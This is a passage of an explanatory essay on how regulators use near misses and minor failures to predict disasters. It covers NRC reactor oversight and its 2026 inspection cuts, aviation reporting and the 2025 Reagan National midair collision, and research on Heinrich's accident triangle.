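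The NRC first proposed a finding worse than green. It estimated that the failure had added 2.7 × 10^-5 a year to the core damage frequency of one reactor and 2.1 × 10^-5 to that of the other, both in the yellow band. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant, put the increases in the 10^-6 and 10^-7 ranges, which would be white and green.

The NRC and TVA never had to settle their disagreement. The NRC scheduled a conference with TVA for 2 May 2024 on a proposed violation involving maintenance procedures for the exhaust valves (NRC, 2024). TVA's investigation traced the failure to a flawed spring that had weakened through fatigue. After reviewing the investigation, the NRC concluded that there had been no performance deficiency, which left only a minor violation over maintenance instructions. The NRC therefore dropped the proposed finding and any extra inspections it would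 have brought.

The danger had still been real. The generator had passed its monthly tests, but most lasted only two hours. By adding up its running time before the breakdown, Hunter estimated that for 246 days it could not have run for the 24 hours that the risk model requires. That estimate assumes steady wear, but the failure would have been a precursor for both reactors even if the period had been only 60 days.

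This division is defensible because punishing TVA for a fault it could not reasonably have foreseen would do little to improve its maintenance, while ignoring the fault would leave other plants exposed to it.

### Consequences for the regulator

The most serious precursors put pressure on the NRC as well as the operator. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the agency to report to Congress on "abnormal occurrences", which include significant precursors. The NRC also counts significant precursors against the safety goals it sets for itself.

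Reactors seldom appear in these reports. None of the nine events in the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) happened at a reactor. Four were medical, and another was the loss of a radioactive source used in industry.

### Can the grades tell plants apart?

For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in the top column, five in the second and none lower. Either nearly all US reactors are run well or the grades are too coarse to show the differences between them, and the distribution alone is not enough to tell which.

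The performance indicators do the least to distinguish between plants. NRC staff found that every indicator result worse than green in the ten years to 2024 involved a plant transient, such as a sudden shutdown. The indicators that don't involve transients were therefore green at every reactor for a decade. They might still discourage operators from letting standards slip, but the NRC couldn't use them to rank plants. Staff planned to replace the whole set, then dropped the idea after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to enough plant data. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls that decision a missed opportunity.

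The columns are also a poor guide to which plants have had precursors. Of the nine reactors that had precursors in 2024, only South Texas 2 was in the second column for 2025. This is partly by design, because a reactor returns to the first column once its operator has resolved the problem. Waterford returned to the first column during 2025.

Green findings are far more common, but their number depends heavily on the inspectors. The gap between the NRC's regional offices in the number of green findings peaked in 2013. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the NRC to analyse the differences between regions. The NRC responded with guidance and training in 2015, after which the regions' numbers converged and the total fell. Staff still consider the "more than minor" test open to subjective interpretation.

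Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that a government shutdown late in 2025 also disrupted inspections, and that the NRC's measure of whether it had completed its baseline inspections was red as a result. Aird does not regard this as a sign of declining performance and expects the measure to return to green in 2026.

### The 2026 cut in inspections

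In February 2026, NRC staff proposed cutting direct inspection at a typical two-reactor plant from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, or 38%. A 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order had told the agency to make oversight more efficient and less burdensome. The staff's main argument was that plants had improved while the hours had barely changed. They cited four trends:

- The yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60% since 2000.
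- Scrams since 2020 were running at about half the rate of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than green had averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000 to 2014.
- Indicator results worse than green had fallen by 86% between the same two periods.

This is good evidence that the fleet is safer than it was in 2000, but weaker evidence that it needs less inspection. The NRC's test found no trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024. The staff attribute much of the fall in serious findings to plant modifications that make any one equipment failure less dangerous. Those modifications reduce risk, but they do not show that operators are making fewer mistakes. The inspections may also have contributed to the improvement. Crowell disputes the claim about inspection hours too, because they peaked at nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, and the proposed cut is about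 48% from that peak.

The staff also proposed a stricter test for recording a finding, under which an issue would generally need to have had some "actual impact". An error that caused an unplanned shutdown would count, but one that might make equipment less reliable in future would be minor, as would a loss of safety margin that left the equipment able to work. Operators would still have to correct minor problems. The new test should be more consistent, but it would remove many of the earliest warnings from the public record. The official who signed for the NRC's Midwest regional office did not concur with the proposal.

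In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved the new test but warned that combining it with fewer inspections "may turn a proactive process into a reactive one". He explained that engineering inspections mostly produce green findings because they check how close equipment is to failing.

Every two years, a team visits each plant to check how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems. Staff wanted to abolish these visits. Over ten years, inspections of this kind had produced 972 findings, 12 of them white, but none of the 12 came from the team visits. Crowell objected that the team's purpose is to judge whether the operator's system works, so that problems never become white findings.

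The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued on 25 March, approved most of the plan. The commissioners kept the team visits but made them smaller and narrower, and scheduled them every three years. They cut engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners approved one every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. Crowell and Marzano had argued for keeping the inspection annual. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size" oversight and reflect the industry's strong safety performance (NRC, 2026). A separate decision cut security inspections by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

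Inspectors will probably find fewer precursors as a result. Eight of the ten in 2024 came from inspection findings, but operators had also filed event reports on seven of them, so the analysts would still have heard about those. The greater danger is from defects that operators don't have to report, such as the Waterford and Sequoyah generator failures, and from those that nobody has noticed. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missed hidden defects and delays in identifying the precursors of declining performance. Their plan also reduces the time inspectors spend checking for boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

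Fewer inspections will also make a falling precursor count harder to interpret. The commissioners ordered a review of the combined effects of the changes and allowed staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. The staff's own assessment is due in December 2028. Crowell had wanted the staff to specify by the end of 2026 which signs would show that the cuts were doing harm, but the commissioners' instructions do not include that deadline.

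## How do aviation authorities use near misses?

Aviation authorities use near misses mainly to find hazards, and they give people who report them some protection from punishment. Unlike the NRC, they rarely calculate how likely an event was to end in disaster, and a high count of near misses seldom has any legal effect by itself. This approach failed near Washington in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided where aircraft had been passing dangerously close to each other for years.

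### The warning that never reached TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in bad weather. When a controller cleared it for the approach, the crew thought they could descend to 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ridge. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

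The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. This arrangement became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, describes the reporting system in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the 2025 collision. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file reports. Specialists at NASA screen them and alert the authorities to any urgent hazard. They then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

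A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record a violation. The breach must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA can bring a case if it learns of the event from someone else, but it cannot use the NASA report as evidence.

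The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The protection also does not cover events that reveal a lack of competence. The system therefore works best for honest mistakes that did no harm.

### What airlines report and record

The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, according to Wei and Heim. They observe that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it.

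Many US airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials. Nobody may use an accepted report as the basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that are late or too vague, or that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

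In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from onboard recorders and use software to search for departures from normal flying, such as a descent that is too steep close to the ground. This can catch events that nobody noticed or chose to report. Analysts can also follow trends across thousands of flights, which would be impossible with voluntary reports.

Pilots accepted this monitoring partly because the law limits its use. The FAA may not use data from a programme it has approved to penalise the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The EU makes flight-data monitoring compulsory for airlines flying aeroplanes of more than 27 tonnes, and requires safeguards for the crews.

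Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has pooled reports and flight data from US airlines, manufacturers and government. Much of this information belongs to the companies, so even the NTSB can see only limited summaries. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

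### How Europe scores a near miss

In the United States, controllers must report when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, but no regulation obliges a pilot to report a near midair collision. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 is broader and requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed kinds of events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish within three months.

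The regulation combines this duty with a just culture, a policy of not punishing people for honest errors they report while still punishing recklessness and concealment. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

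Since January 2023, national authorities have had to score these events with the European Risk Classification Scheme. The score's letter gives the size of the accident that could have happened, up to X for one that might kill more than 100 people. Its number, from 0 to 9, shows how much protection was left, with 0 meaning none.

To find the number, an analyst works through eight kinds of barrier, from the design of the aircraft to a last-second recovery. The analyst adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the sequence and of any that were still in reserve. A total of 0 scores 0, a total of 1 or 2 scores 1, a total of 3 or 4 scores 2, and so on. In this simplified example, an airliner with 150 people aboard passes 300 feet from a helicopter:

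| How the aircraft avoided a collision | Barriers counted, with weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A cockpit alarm sounded and the crew climbed | Warning system (3), late recovery (1) | X2 |
| No alarm sounded, but a pilot looked up and swerved | Late recovery (1) | X1 |
| Nobody noticed, and they missed by chance | None | X0 |

The distance is the same each time, but the score depends on whether a safeguard or luck prevented an accident. Each step down in the number multiplies the scheme's risk value by ten, so one X0 event counts as much as a hundred X2 events.

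The European scheme uses the same few weights for every airline and airport, whereas the NRC's conditional core damage probability comes from a model of the particular plant. The scheme is quick enough to use on very large numbers of reports, and authorities can use the scores to decide which reports to examine first. The scores are not probabilities, so adding them up would not give an expected number of crashes.

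### Targets without penalties

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires countries to run safety programmes under Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. Airlines, airports and air traffic services must have safety management systems. Both the programmes and the systems rely on safety performance indicators, such as the number of unstable landing approaches per 10,000 flights. A safety performance target is the value an airline or country intends to reach for an indicator over a given period.

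ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* has described a way to set alert levels from an indicator's history. Suppose an airline has averaged 20 unstable approaches per 10,000 flights, with a month-to-month standard deviation of 3. The airline would investigate after one month above 29, two months in a row above 26 or three in a row above 23. These thresholds are three, two and one standard deviations above the average.

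Missing a target does not normally break the law. An airline chooses most of its own targets, and when it misses one, its regulator expects it to find out why and respond. The regulator can, however, take enforcement action against an airline for failing to monitor its safety or correct problems. ICAO cannot fine a country that misses its target. Its auditors check whether the country has the laws, staff and procedures that a safety programme needs. The EU sets binding safety targets for air traffic control providers, but these are based on how well developed a provider's safety management is, not on how many near misses it has.

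In nuclear regulation, the NRC itself sets the thresholds, and a reactor with too many unplanned shutdowns gets extra inspections whether or not its operator thinks they are needed. Aviation regulators have no set number of near misses at which they automatically inspect an airline or close a flight path. They have to decide to act, and that depends on someone recognising the danger in the data.

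Aviation has strict numerical limits for individual flights, such as the distance controllers must usually keep between aircraft. But under a practice called visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft can ask to take over responsibility for avoiding it. Controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport used visual separation heavily to fit helicopters around airliners.

### The collision at Reagan National

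On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet was turning towards runway 33 when an army Black Hawk helicopter flew into its path. The helicopter's instructor had twice told the controller that the crew could see the airliner and had asked for visual separation. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

The published helicopter route, Route 4, had a maximum altitude of 200 feet where it crossed the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at that limit over the eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet of separation from an airliner on the normal glide path. This figure comes from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the board's chair that reproduces the report's analysis.

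After the accident, ASIAS analysts searched radar data for earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport. They found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about one for every 62 of the airport's 944,179 commercial flights in that period. In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

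The larger figure includes many encounters that were probably under control. Radar cannot show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight, and a mile is sometimes a comfortable distance. The 85 closest cases are harder to dismiss. None ended in a collision, but by the rule of three, that record was still compatible with a collision risk as high as about 3.5% per encounter, if the encounters were independent and equally dangerous.

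Many organisations held part of the evidence:

| Source | Who could use it | Events near the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and ASIAS | 85 close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 26 close calls with helicopters | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 90 close calls with helicopters | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 |
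| NASA's reporting system | The public | 33 close calls with helicopters | 1988 to 2024 |
| Flight-data monitoring | Airlines and ASIAS | 78 alarms telling airline crews to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 |
| Radar flight paths | FAA air traffic staff | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 |
| Army near-miss reports | The army | None | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 |

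The 85 pilot reports are not the same events as the 85 closest radar encounters. Pilots filed fewer than two such reports a month, while radar detected about 390 encounters a month at the wider distance. A helicopter passing underneath at night may leave no trace. Reporting can be much more complete when an event is unmistakable, and a bird strike usually leaves a mark. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

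### Why nobody acted

The FAA had the radar data, but its staff mostly used it to study how efficiently traffic moved and had not used it to track close encounters or helicopters flying above their permitted altitude. The agency also had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily compare airports. The danger at Reagan National was visible in the records, but other airports' records might have looked just as bad.

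One indicator that did allow comparisons between airports was the rate of alarms telling airliner crews to climb or descend. Near Reagan National, the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. A senior FAA official testified that the agency's analyses had not singled out the airport for collision risk. Those analyses combined all the airport's traffic, which hid the problem with helicopters.

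The indicator could also miss close encounters at the place where the accident happened. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners do not issue these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, because they would give too many false alarms. An airliner crossing Route 4 on its way to runway 33 could therefore come very close to a helicopter without adding to the count. The regional jet's crew did hear "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but that warning does not tell pilots to climb or descend.

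Another FAA system automatically selected risky encounters for staff to review. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy explains that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, two aircraft can pass very close together without breaking any rule. The reviewers also did not normally look for pilots' voluntary reports, from which they could have learned how an encounter seemed from the cockpit.

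Some controllers had understood the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or abolishing that section of Route 4. It repeated the proposal in later years, but members recalled being told little about why senior managers had not adopted it. The group also asked for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground traffic.

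FAA rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that managers had often discouraged staff from reporting losses of separation because the reports made the tower look bad. The specialist also described retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting problems, and they had filed 520 voluntary reports over about twelve years. Staff may have withheld some information out of fear, but the FAA also failed to act on a lot of the information it received.

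The army knew much less. It did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its pilots had reported no near misses in the area. Helicopter operators often did not know that their helicopters had set off an airliner's alarm, because nobody told them. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that this was happening.

The NTSB's summary of the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. More reporting would have helped the Army, but the FAA already had enough information to investigate the route. It lacked a rule requiring it to investigate once encounters reached a certain number or severity.

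### What the FAA has changed

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport within two days of the collision. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, which went further than the NTSB's urgent recommendation. It made the helicopter restrictions permanent in January 2026, with exceptions for essential operations. According to FAA statements, it also cut the airport's arrivals from 36 an hour to 26 and later allowed 30.

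The FAA has begun to act on precursors elsewhere. In February 2025 it started using AI tools to search for other places where helicopters and aeroplanes were coming too close. In a trial near Los Angeles, it lowered the circuit that aircraft fly around Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet to keep them away from flights landing at Burbank. Preliminary data showed fewer collision alarms among the Burbank arrivals, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026.

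In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between aeroplanes and helicopters crossing their paths near busy airports nationwide. Controllers must now use radar to keep such aircraft a set distance apart. The FAA cited recent near misses, including one on 2 March in which a helicopter turned away from an aeroplane landing at Burbank. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* that the agency decided in November to make the ban permanent from 24 December. These near misses led to a binding rule without another crash, but the FAA looked for them only because of the Washington collision.

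The NTSB also wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss. The definition and database would let outsiders compare airports and ask why nothing had been done about the worst ones.

By September 2026, the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB*, 2026). One dispute concerns equipment that would show pilots where nearby aircraft are and sound an alert. Simulations indicated it could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, but the FAA had not committed to requiring it. In November, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* concluded that some of the hazards around the airport remained.

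### When a near miss looks like a success

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss even when they have all the facts. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded, and others that a design flaw had destroyed it. A third group read that the flaw had caused a problem but that the spacecraft had survived because of the chance position of the sun. The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions, but the near-miss group rated the manager about as highly as the success group did, and much more highly than the failure group did.

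Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for a similar pattern among US airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline had fewer accidents after experiencing more accidents or near misses. Their statistical model compared each airline with its own record at other times, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the results.

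The researchers found that airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They found no improvement after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. These findings do not show whether airlines with more incidents have more fatal crashes. The data end in the year that ASIAS began, so airlines may since have become better at learning from near misses without obvious danger.

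Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin suggest that people become more careful after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, but more willing to take risks if they see it as a disaster that was avoided.

Controllers and pilots at Reagan National had many reasons to see their close encounters as routine. Visual separation had worked thousands of times, so controllers came to expect that it would work again. An army instructor told investigators about sometimes reporting an airliner in sight before seeing it, if it was too far away to be an immediate threat. Warnings were also common. In the half hour before the collision, the tower's conflict alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and researchers have estimated that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance. The alarm sounded again about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller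 asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and the instructor on board said that they could.

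## When do minor failures predict disasters, and when do they not?

Minor failures predict disasters if they are early steps towards the same disaster and the chance of progressing from one to the other stays roughly constant. The close encounters near Reagan National were such steps, because a small change in course or height could have turned each one into a collision. Most workplace injuries are different, since a worker who twists an ankle on a staircase has not begun a sequence that could end in an explosion. Safety managers have still treated injury counts as a warning of disaster for most of a century, largely because of a book published in 1931.

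### Heinrich's triangle

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes how H. W. Heinrich, who wrote *Industrial Accident Prevention*, used insurance claims to estimate the outcomes of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person. He estimated that about 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a disabling injury. These figures became known as Heinrich's triangle because drawings of them put the disabling injury at the top and the harmless accidents at the bottom.

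People have drawn two claims from the triangle. One is that accidents of different severities occur in a stable ratio, so an employer that halves its minor accidents should expect half as many disabling ones. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so reducing one reduces the other.

Wright argues that researchers have confused these claims for decades, and uses a level crossing to show the difference. A car may be on the track because the driver tried to beat the train or fell asleep, or because the warning lights failed. Whether anybody dies depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. If the railway introduces faster trains, a larger share of its crossing accidents will be fatal, even though their causes haven't changed.

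If harmless and deadly accidents share causes, a regulator may learn what would cause a deadly one by investigating a harmless one, even if the ratio between the two is not stable. But it cannot work out the risk of death from a count of harmless accidents unless it knows the ratio.

The ratio of minor incidents to serious ones varies widely. In 1976 Frank Bird, who worked for an insurer, published an analysis of 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible harm. German accident records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratio also depends on the type of work. For example, a railway maintenance worker who has a close encounter with a train is likely to be either unhurt or killed.

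Ratios also change over time. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos revised after his death, reported that the US accident frequency rate had fallen by 80% over 40 years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by only 67%. Both declined a lot, as one would expect if they share some causes. But since accidents fell to 20% of their earlier rate and the worst outcomes fell only to 33%, the number of worst outcomes per accident rose by about 65%.

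Heinrich's evidence that minor and serious accidents share causes was weaker still. It came from 50,000 accident reports, and he appears to have personally assigned each a single cause without explaining how. The 1980 edition rejected the hypothesis, noting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of the worst cases.

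Wright objects that these are types of accident, not causes. Poor training, for example, could lead one worker to touch a live cable and another to drop a crate. The objection is fair, but the type of accident still matters to a regulator, because an employer can reduce crate injuries by buying better lifting equipment without reducing the danger from live cables.

### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

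Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one UK railway company. Seventeen caused death or injury, 25 caused damage, and 198 were near misses. Wright classified the causes of each under 21 headings, from lapses of attention to company culture, and compared how often each heading appeared at each level of severity. If the hypothesis were true and poor training made up 10% of the causes of near misses, for instance, it should also make up about 10% of the causes of injuries.

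The comparison used percentages because the company had investigated some incidents more thoroughly than others. Wright identified an average of 4.6 causes for each incident with a death or injury, but 2.9 for each near miss.

Three of the 21 headings differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors due to a lack of knowledge. Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents and near misses at one UK company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) studied trains that had passed red signals on Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

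The UK result of 18 out of 21 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 17 most serious incidents yielded only 78 causes, an average of fewer than four per heading, so the test could detect only large differences. Among the exceptions, poor training and lack of knowledge were more prominent in the incidents that hurt people, so a company that relied on near-miss reports would underestimate both.

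Finnish researchers, however, compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and concluded that they had different causes, although Wright criticises them for not testing which causes differed. In a US study of 371 errors in blood transfusion, near misses and actual errors had similar causes when the actual or potential harm was significant, but different causes when it was trivial. The researchers used a very strict test of statistical significance, so they could have missed some differences among the dangerous events.

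The transfusion study fits an argument by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who proposes a separate triangle for each kind of accident. On this view, only some near misses could have become disasters, and only those are likely to share a disaster's causes. Hale found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant came from activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Another study of chemical plants found little or no correlation between such injuries and leaks of dangerous substances.

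### Do places with more minor failures have more deaths?

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, ran the largest test of whether a count of minor failures predicts deaths. They used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether a mine with more minor events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The records included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

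The table gives the amount by which each extra event multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

| Event in the previous year | On its own | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
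| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent effect came from the size of the mines. A mine with more workers has more injuries of every kind, and more deaths, even if it is no more dangerous for each worker. Once Yorio and Moore adjusted for size, ordinary injuries lost their predictive value, but events without injury kept a little. About three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Yorio and Moore suggest that these falls could easily have killed someone in slightly different circumstances.

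They found no fixed ratio. They estimated that about 83 events without injury match the effect of one disabling injury, but they reached this figure by adding percentages. Odds ratios should be multiplied, which gives about 25 from their own results, or about 16 after the adjustments. The results also depended on how they defined severity. When they grouped mines by total working days lost, the risk of a death rose steadily with severity, consistent with the triangle.

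The study is good evidence that some minor events predict later deaths, but it does not prove that preventing those events would prevent deaths. It also covers mostly single deaths, because few mines lost more than one worker in a year. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), again found that less severe incidents at US mines can predict deaths the next year, though with significant caveats.

Among large US airlines, however, those with more non-fatal events tended to have a slightly lower death risk. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang calculated each airline's death risk, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed, and compared it with the airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents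 and −0.34 for serious accidents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the airlines may all have been equally safe. If they were, there was no most dangerous airline for a count of minor events to identify. Barnett and Wang found that USAir's death risk from 1987 to 1996 was about five times that of the other main airlines, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. If fatal accidents had struck these airlines purely by chance, a record as uneven as that of 1987 to 1996 would still have had an 11% probability.

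Trends over time provide better evidence. In *Measure for measure*, Barnett (2007) reports that US domestic jet accidents more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. The share of accidents that were disasters therefore fell at least sixteenfold. Anyone who judged the risk of disaster by the number of accidents would have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

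Minor failures are hard to interpret partly because an accident without deaths may be evidence that the safeguards work. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba without any deaths. Barnett points out that this counts as one accident in the statistics, as does a crash that kills everyone on board.

### How much can an injury rate tell anyone?

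Many companies measure safety by their total recordable incident rate (TRIR). This is the number of injuries and illnesses, per 200,000 hours worked, that US rules require an employer to record. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one recorded case a year for every 100 full-time employees.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 17 years of construction data. It concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and have no discernible association with deaths. ENR later reported that the findings led some safety professionals to concentrate more on deaths and less on broken arms and sprained ankles.

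One of the researchers' hypothetical companies has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. Another has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The second looks much safer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the first company's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.0 and the second's from about 0.5 to 1.2. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 employees working for a year.

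A measure this noisy would show little association with deaths even if injuries and deaths had the same causes. The finding is therefore a good reason to stop ranking contractors by injury rate, but only weak evidence against the common-cause hypothesis.

Some oil industry figures seem to contradict this. Wright cites a correlation of 0.66 between the number of injuries that kept people off work and the number of deaths. These appear to be totals, not rates, so size may explain much of the correlation, as it did in the mines. The correlation was only 0.47 for injuries that led to restricted duties. Managers often decide whether an injured worker gets lighter duties, and some companies did not report these cases.

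The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. A rockfall that misses a miner and a cut that needs stitches are both minor events, but only the rockfall came close to killing someone. Studies that group all minor events will find a strong or weak relationship with disasters depending on what share of those events could have killed someone.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

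In March 2005, workers restarted a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower without letting any out. A faulty instrument gave them a false reading of the level, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the air, and a cloud of vapour spread across the ground and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them in or near temporary office trailers, and injured about 180.

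The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries. In 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded that this low rate had misled BP about process safety, the control of dangerous materials and reactions. A separate panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reached a similar conclusion about BP's five US refineries.

Injury rates were a poor guide to the danger because the measures that prevent most everyday injuries, such as handrails, gloves and rules about ladders, can't stop a tower from overflowing. But there had been other warnings. Vapour had escaped from the same chimney at least eight times between 1994 and 2004, and the liquid in the tower had risen abnormally high in most start-ups over the previous five years. The refinery did not investigate those start-ups as near misses.

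On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a rig in the Gulf of Mexico. They praised the crew for going seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Earlier that day, the crew had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. That evening, gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

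The Deepwater Horizon blowout also had more relevant warnings. In March the rig's crew had taken about half an hour to notice that fluid was flowing into the well. Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew, in the North Sea, had also wrongly believed that a well was sealed, but had closed it in time. The presidential commission on the disaster found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons from that incident to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

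After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for an industry standard on measuring process safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published it as Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) in April 2010, the month of the blowout. The standard separates process safety from personal injuries and divides its indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What companies count | Example | Suitable for public comparison? |
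|---|---|---|---|
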